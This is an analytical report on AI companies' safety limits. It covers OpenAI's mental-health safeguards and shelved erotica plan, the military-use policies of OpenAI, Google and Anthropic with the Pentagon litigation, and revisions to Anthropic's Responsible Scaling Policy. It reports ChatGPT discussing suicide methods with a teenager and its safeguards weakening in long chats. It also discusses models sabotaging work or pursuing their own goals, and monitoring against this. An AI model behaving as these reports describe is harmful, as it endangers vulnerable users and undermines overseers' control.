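Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

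OpenAI had some warning before the lawsuits. Its researchers and an MIT lab had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later.

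OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. On 26 August, the company referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. In September, OpenAI promised parental controls and began sending sensitive messages to models that it thought would handle them more carefully. Some GPT-4o users disliked being switched to another model mid-chat, and Nick Turley acknowledged their "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

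The Raine family later added the more serious allegation that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing and weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged. If this is true, some of the 2025 tightening restored protection that OpenAI itself had removed.

### What Altman announced

Altman wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems. He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had new tools and had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". From about December, it would also allow "erotica for verified adults". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

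The post covered both the caution about distress, which was a few months old, and the ban on erotica, which dated from 2021. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team when the ban was introduced, described its origin in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. A customer was running a text role-playing game on OpenAI's models, and many of the stories turned sexual, including some that were violent or involved children. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotic uses mainly because users were forming intense attachments to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental-health problems, and the company had no good tools for managing this.

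Lifting the older ban therefore required evidence that erotic conversations would not harm vulnerable adults, and a reliable way to keep children out. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could reliably keep children out. Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films. Two months earlier, he had said he was proud that the company had resisted boosting growth by adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

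### How many people the figures describe

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users showed signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those percentages into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
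|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had not changed, the first row would represent about 630,000 people and each of the others about 1.35 million.

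These are signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anything. Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot. According to figures that Platformer quotes, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

Small detection errors can also change the estimates considerably, because the signs OpenAI is looking for are rare. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and that a detector finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 others. Without a correction for these errors, the company would report 0.07%. If another detector found the same 4 but wrongly flagged 6, the figure would be 0.10% for the same users. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty and warned that its estimates might change materially.

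### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, eleven days before Altman's post. It reported that the new version of GPT-5 gave answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines 65% to 80% less often. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's answers. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

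| Topic | Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The figures for real use are the most relevant, but OpenAI published only the percentage reduction, not the rate of bad answers before or after. A 65% fall could take that rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

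The automated scores improved most but deserve the least weight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models graded the tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models were getting wrong. An old model will do badly on cases chosen because it failed them, so a new model can look much better partly because it makes different mistakes. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance.

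The best evidence came from the clinicians, who compared more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. By their ratings, the new model gave between 48 and 61 undesired answers for every 100 from GPT-4o, which is a real improvement but leaves a large problem. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That is modest, since two people who each called half the answers good at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI had also assembled the network they belonged to, and Georgetown Law (2025) questioned how independent they were.

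On psychosis and delusions, the automated tests imply that bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two comparisons measured the drop from different older models, so they don't contradict each other. But OpenAI could have had the clinicians rate August's GPT-5 too, which would have shown whether the automated graders were too generous.

The one check from outside the company came from the MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study. It found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. That weakness matters because erotica might well increase users' attachment to the chatbot.

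This evidence makes it likely that the October model handled distress better than its predecessors. It supports much more weakly the claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems, and it is barely relevant to erotica. OpenAI was training ChatGPT to encourage overly reliant users to spend time with other people. A chatbot playing a lover would often have to do nearly the opposite, and none of the published tests covered that situation.

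### Adler's demand for proof

In the New York Times essay, which appeared the same week as the data, Adler argued that OpenAI should prove ChatGPT was safe enough before bringing erotica back. Adler mainly complained that the company had published its figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted by Deepfake Watch. A single week's figures cannot show whether a problem is shrinking. Adler wanted OpenAI to report regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data.

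OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler directly. In its October post, it had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods were still changing. Changing methods do make comparison difficult, but the standard solution is to apply the new method to old data too. OpenAI did this with its automated tests, running the new ones on the August model. It could have done something similar with a sample of earlier conversations, if it had kept them and could protect users' privacy.

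OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature that would alert a person the user had chosen if the user was in crisis. It also described new tests based on long simulated conversations, but gave no new estimates of how many users were in trouble.

The share of users who talk about suicide could fall because ChatGPT helped them, because they went elsewhere, or because millions of untroubled people joined. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to follow users over time and find out whether they got help, got worse or ended up in hospital. An essay published by UC Riverside (2025) criticized OpenAI for withholding the usage records such research needs. The company was offering researchers grants of $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was about $643,000.

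### Age prediction as a condition

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. The system applies extra protections to accounts it judges likely to belong to someone under 18. An adult misjudged as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the launch to the upcoming adult content, and OpenAI said in its announcement that age prediction would help it "treat adults like adults".

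This safeguard is weaker than the phrase "verified adults" suggests. Only users the system classifies as minors have to prove their age, so a teenager misclassified as an adult never has to. At one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to erotic chats.

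OpenAI could set the system to classify more users as teenagers, but then more adults would have to identify themselves. If ChatGPT has around 800 million adult users a week, mistaking another 1% of them for teenagers would affect 8 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were already complaining about this in early 2026. OpenAI could instead require proof of age from everyone who wants erotica. That would keep out far more children and wouldn't affect other users, but adults would have to trust the companies not to connect their identity with their sexual conversations.

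OpenAI replied that its error rate was within the normal range for the industry and that it was working on accuracy. Even if that is true, a normal error rate could still be too high for this purpose. OpenAI had not said in advance what rate it would accept.

### From a December launch to no launch date

OpenAI postponed the adult feature from December to the first quarter of 2026. In January the company described its plans to its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists it had introduced on the day of Altman's post. The members unanimously objected. They thought erotica would encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, and OpenAI told it that the plan would go ahead.

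Some people inside OpenAI also opposed the plan. Altman had not warned staff before the October post, and some employees worried about compulsive use and about users seeking ever more extreme material. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost that job soon after objecting to the plan, according to TechRadar. OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to the objections and cited an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister called "absolutely false".

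In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products but still intended to release the feature. Later that month it told the Financial Times it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) summarises the reasons. OpenAI said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment to AI, and that it wanted to do long-term research. It also wanted to drop "side quests" and focus on products such as coding assistants. People familiar with the work said engineers had struggled to train the models to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. Investors were also uneasy, and some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

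Of Altman's two conditions, the age check failed more clearly, because it had been measured and the result was poor. In October Altman had treated the mental-health condition as already met, but in March the company conceded that it lacked the evidence to know whether it had been, at least for erotica. Adler had made a similar argument five months earlier.

It is less clear that either failure led OpenAI to drop the plan. The company knew about the age errors and the council's objections while it was still planning to launch, and it gave up only when the feature also looked like a poor use of money and staff. Commercial pressure favoured caution in this case but might not in the next. With a more accurate age check and a better business case, OpenAI could revive the plan without any new evidence about attachment.

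OpenAI has since tightened the rules for younger users. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version in which it tries to enrol young people automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it in October and found that some promised protections did not work (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). So even a teenager whose age OpenAI guesses correctly may not get the protection the company describes. The ban on erotica was still in force in September, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that the adult feature had no launch date.

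## Bans on military use: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

A ban on military use mainly protects people other than the user, whereas OpenAI's limits on mental-health and erotic conversations protect the people who use ChatGPT. The customer who wants a military ban lifted may also be a government. OpenAI deleted its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on military use, and the US government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

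### OpenAI's deletion in 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The ban on weapons survived, but an army could now argue that it was allowed to use ChatGPT for anything that didn't directly hurt someone. Palazzolo suggested in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that ChatGPT could help military analysts interpret data or write software.

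OpenAI announced the rewrite in a blog post that said the policies were now more readable, The Independent reported, but it did not announce that it had deleted the phrase. The public learned of the deletion from The Intercept (2024) two days after the change. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. According to The Decoder, Felix would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

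OpenAI also gave a more specific reason, which Army Technology quotes. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old policy left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This was a fault in the old wording, since "military" covers cybersecurity projects as well as weapons. But OpenAI could have fixed it by adding an exception for defensive work. Deleting the phrase instead opened up a much wider range of uses, which the DARPA example does little to justify.

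### Google's change in 2025

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone surveillance. The company did not renew its contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue: weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that broke principles of international law. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the list was still on Google's site on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February.

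The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). These commitments are much harder to break than the old ones. If Google had sold a missile-targeting system in 2024, it would have violated a specific sentence in its principles, but under the new text it could sell the same system after a careful review. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the US privacy group EPIC objected to the vaguer language.

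In a blog post explaining its new principles, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI development (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba (2025), *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* adds that the company cited the need to support democracies' national security. But the post did not mention the promises Google had dropped, as The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) noted. Journalists had to work out what was missing from the new text, as they had with OpenAI's.

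Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* reported that the change alarmed employees. Staff opposition had helped produce the pledge in 2018 but did not stop Google from dropping it in 2025.

### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

Anthropic had also loosened its rules for military customers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human in control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

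In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, the company believed from its training and testing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy people's location records legally, and a model might be able to study the movements of millions of people, which analysts could never do by hand.

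Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the military to sabotage. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

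Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

### The government's retaliation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He made the formal designation on 3 March. Departments including the Treasury, State and Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if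 the measures remained in force.

The government based its justification on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. As evidence of the company's attitude, he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. Press reports linked the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

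Anthropic also had no way of doing what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a version of Claude, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could enforce its own two limits only through the contract. The government eventually stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Michael still seems to have thought a deal was possible. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

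### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military purchasing that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
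| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing before the decision | Required | Not required, because of urgency |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin ruled that the designation and the orders of 27 February were retaliation for protected speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the posts that announced the measures. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for sensitive work.

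The Washington court split 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, since its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic might have no secret switch, but said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage". She concluded that the law covers deception but not a contractor who openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes.

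The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict more directly over motive. The refused contract term explains well why the Pentagon would take Claude out of its own systems, which was the measure before the Washington court. It is a much weaker explanation for making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin's explanation fits the facts of that broader ban better.

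Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now. The Pentagon may not need the designation much longer, because in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

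### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two prohibitions sound the same as Anthropic's.

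The contract is weaker than that list. It begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused, and then largely restates existing law. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon cannot widen its permission by rewriting them. That protects against later loosening, but the clause still doesn't require human control over any weapon for which today's rules don't require it.

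The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics quickly attacked it, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's description of the protection "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

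This was a substantial improvement, because purchased data was one of the clearest gaps in the law. But the new text still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and the amended clause does not obviously prevent that.

OpenAI has a better claim to be ahead on enforcement. It runs its models on cloud servers rather than on military devices, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons. It also controls its safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government, whereas Anthropic had only its contract to enforce its limits. But the work is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's classifiers catch a forbidden use or what happens when they do. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not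 to expect any proof. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, and later apologised for the message in a statement by Anthropic.

OpenAI's control over its safeguards also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael objected to a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do this with a deployed model, but OpenAI presumably can, because it hosts the model and updates its filters. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI, which suggests that it cared more about the "all lawful" wording, or about Anthropic's public defiance, than about technical control.

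### Who should decide

The Pentagon's central argument is serious. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, the limits on American forces would depend partly on which company had won the contract. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a military that relies on a model cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over some lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic had once proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions. Such calls would have given Anthropic a part in operational decisions, which it denies wanting.

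In Anthropic's favour, the maker of a system often knows best how it fails. An engineer who thinks a bridge is too weak for tanks should say so, and can refuse to certify it, even if the army has the legal right to drive across. Anthropic had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the bridge comparison supports only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons, which Amodei defended partly on grounds of reliability. The case for limiting surveillance was about what a government should be allowed to know.

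Tests could therefore settle only a small part of the dispute. They could measure how often Claude picks the wrong target, and the Pentagon's rules require realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful deaths are acceptable. A better test result might strengthen the objection to surveillance, because a model that profiles millions of people accurately threatens their privacy more than one that makes mistakes. No benchmark could show that OpenAI was right to want clearer rules in 2024, or that Google was right to want democracies to lead in AI.

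These are questions of law and values, which is a reason for elected governments rather than companies to decide them. That reason is weaker where the law lags behind the technology, since a use may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it. A company that declines such work leaves the government free to find another supplier or to pass a law. Governments can also press developers to restrict models more tightly, as they did with some releases in 2026.

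The two sides were closer on the freedom to walk away than their public statements suggest. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose whichever supplier it likes, and Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company can decline its business. They disagree about what consequences a company may face for refusing. If a developer can lose its other customers, developers will set their limits partly to avoid angering the government, and outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether a company dropped a restriction because it had become unnecessary. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the demands and risking the label.

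In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their rival Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

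## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to stop training or deploying a model that it could not make safe enough. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already required and promised to publish much more about its risks. It did not mention the Pentagon when it explained the changes.

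### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. Like most later policies, it required a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL), at each level of dangerous ability. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and dealt mainly with the risk that people of modest means and expertise would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards more capable models would need.

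The commitment to pause followed from this design. If a model in training was about to reach the ASL-3 threshold and the filters would not be ready for another six months, Anthropic would have to wait, even if its competitors did not.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an exception to the pause commitment through the policy's versions. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment was therefore conditional in principle from the start, and became more so with the second version.

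Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a summary that calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it puts the exception to that commitment in a footnote.

### Revisions before the rewrite

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, including five times in 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes between versions. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

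| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
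| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; says Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | A trust connected to the company can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another definition of the AI research threshold; fewer staff get fully unredacted reports |

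When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it disclosed that a review of the first year had found four places where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its updates page. For instance, Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version relaxed or reworded the rule in three of the four cases. The interval between full rounds of testing went from three months to six.

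Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable, and a rule that forces staff to rush their tests is bad. But when the company's practice didn't match its policy, it usually changed the policy.

The May 2025 revision was more awkward because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, then activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. The standard is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. It already didn't cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insider whom a state had compromised.

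Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a general method of defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. Because it made the change just before the standard took effect, outsiders could not tell whether the company had found a better rule or realized it could not meet the old one.

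As a precaution, Anthropic activated filters and tighter security. It had not established that any model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The policy worked as intended in this case. Anthropic says that having to comply led it to develop better classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the business.

### What version 3.0 changed

For each of four dangers, the new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do on its own and, separately, a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

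| Danger | Anthropic's own plans | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that help experts develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | The same argument, even against well-resourced groups |
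| Models with enough access to sabotage important work | Publish their abilities, their tendencies and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models that automate AI research | Complete certain security and monitoring projects, and publish the results | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

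Anthropic promises particular protections in the first two rows and mainly information in the third. Some of the recommendations were commitments in the old policy. The most important of these was security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

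The policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, no competitor is close to having such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic must do at least as well. Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, the situation in which people most wanted to know what Anthropic would do. Version 3.1 added that the company can pause whenever it thinks best but does not require it to, and Anthropic did pause some training in 2026.

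Anthropic also replaced a threshold that it was struggling to show its models had not crossed. Under the old policy, once a model could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said it was increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that required a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

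Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6 and the risk of sabotage, which covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered, so little documentation was lost. But Anthropic no longer had a rule that would soon have required an affirmative case, and outsiders had one fewer test that could show that it had fallen short.

### What Anthropic promised instead

The rewrite introduced two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will openly grade its progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them.

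The early results are respectable. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the experimental security projects on its list. In October it completed a goal to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal almost three months ahead of schedule.

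A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what the company does to prevent it and how much risk remains. It covers all the models available to the public and some that only staff can use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust is a body of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

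Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that a reader of the public version could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Testing the three reasons

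Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the higher requirements alone.

Anthropic gave biology as its example of ambiguity. A low score on a test of biological knowledge is good evidence that a model could not help much with a weapon. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it no longer has that evidence. But high scores do not prove that a model could help, because answering questions well is different from getting an inexperienced person through difficult laboratory work. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials are slow. If a trial takes nine months and a developer releases a stronger model every three months (these numbers are invented), the result describes a model three releases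 old.

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The problem is real, but it is a weak reason for dropping the commitment to pause, because the policy already had a way to handle it. From 2024, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. It added safeguards on this basis in May 2025. Ambiguity was a bigger problem for Anthropic's hope that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, because it is hard to persuade them with an inconclusive result.

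The political reason was mostly accurate in February 2026. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, as Anthropic acknowledged, but these rules largely required companies to publish and follow their own plans. They would not have made a competitor pause when Anthropic did. Williams and Freund reply that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

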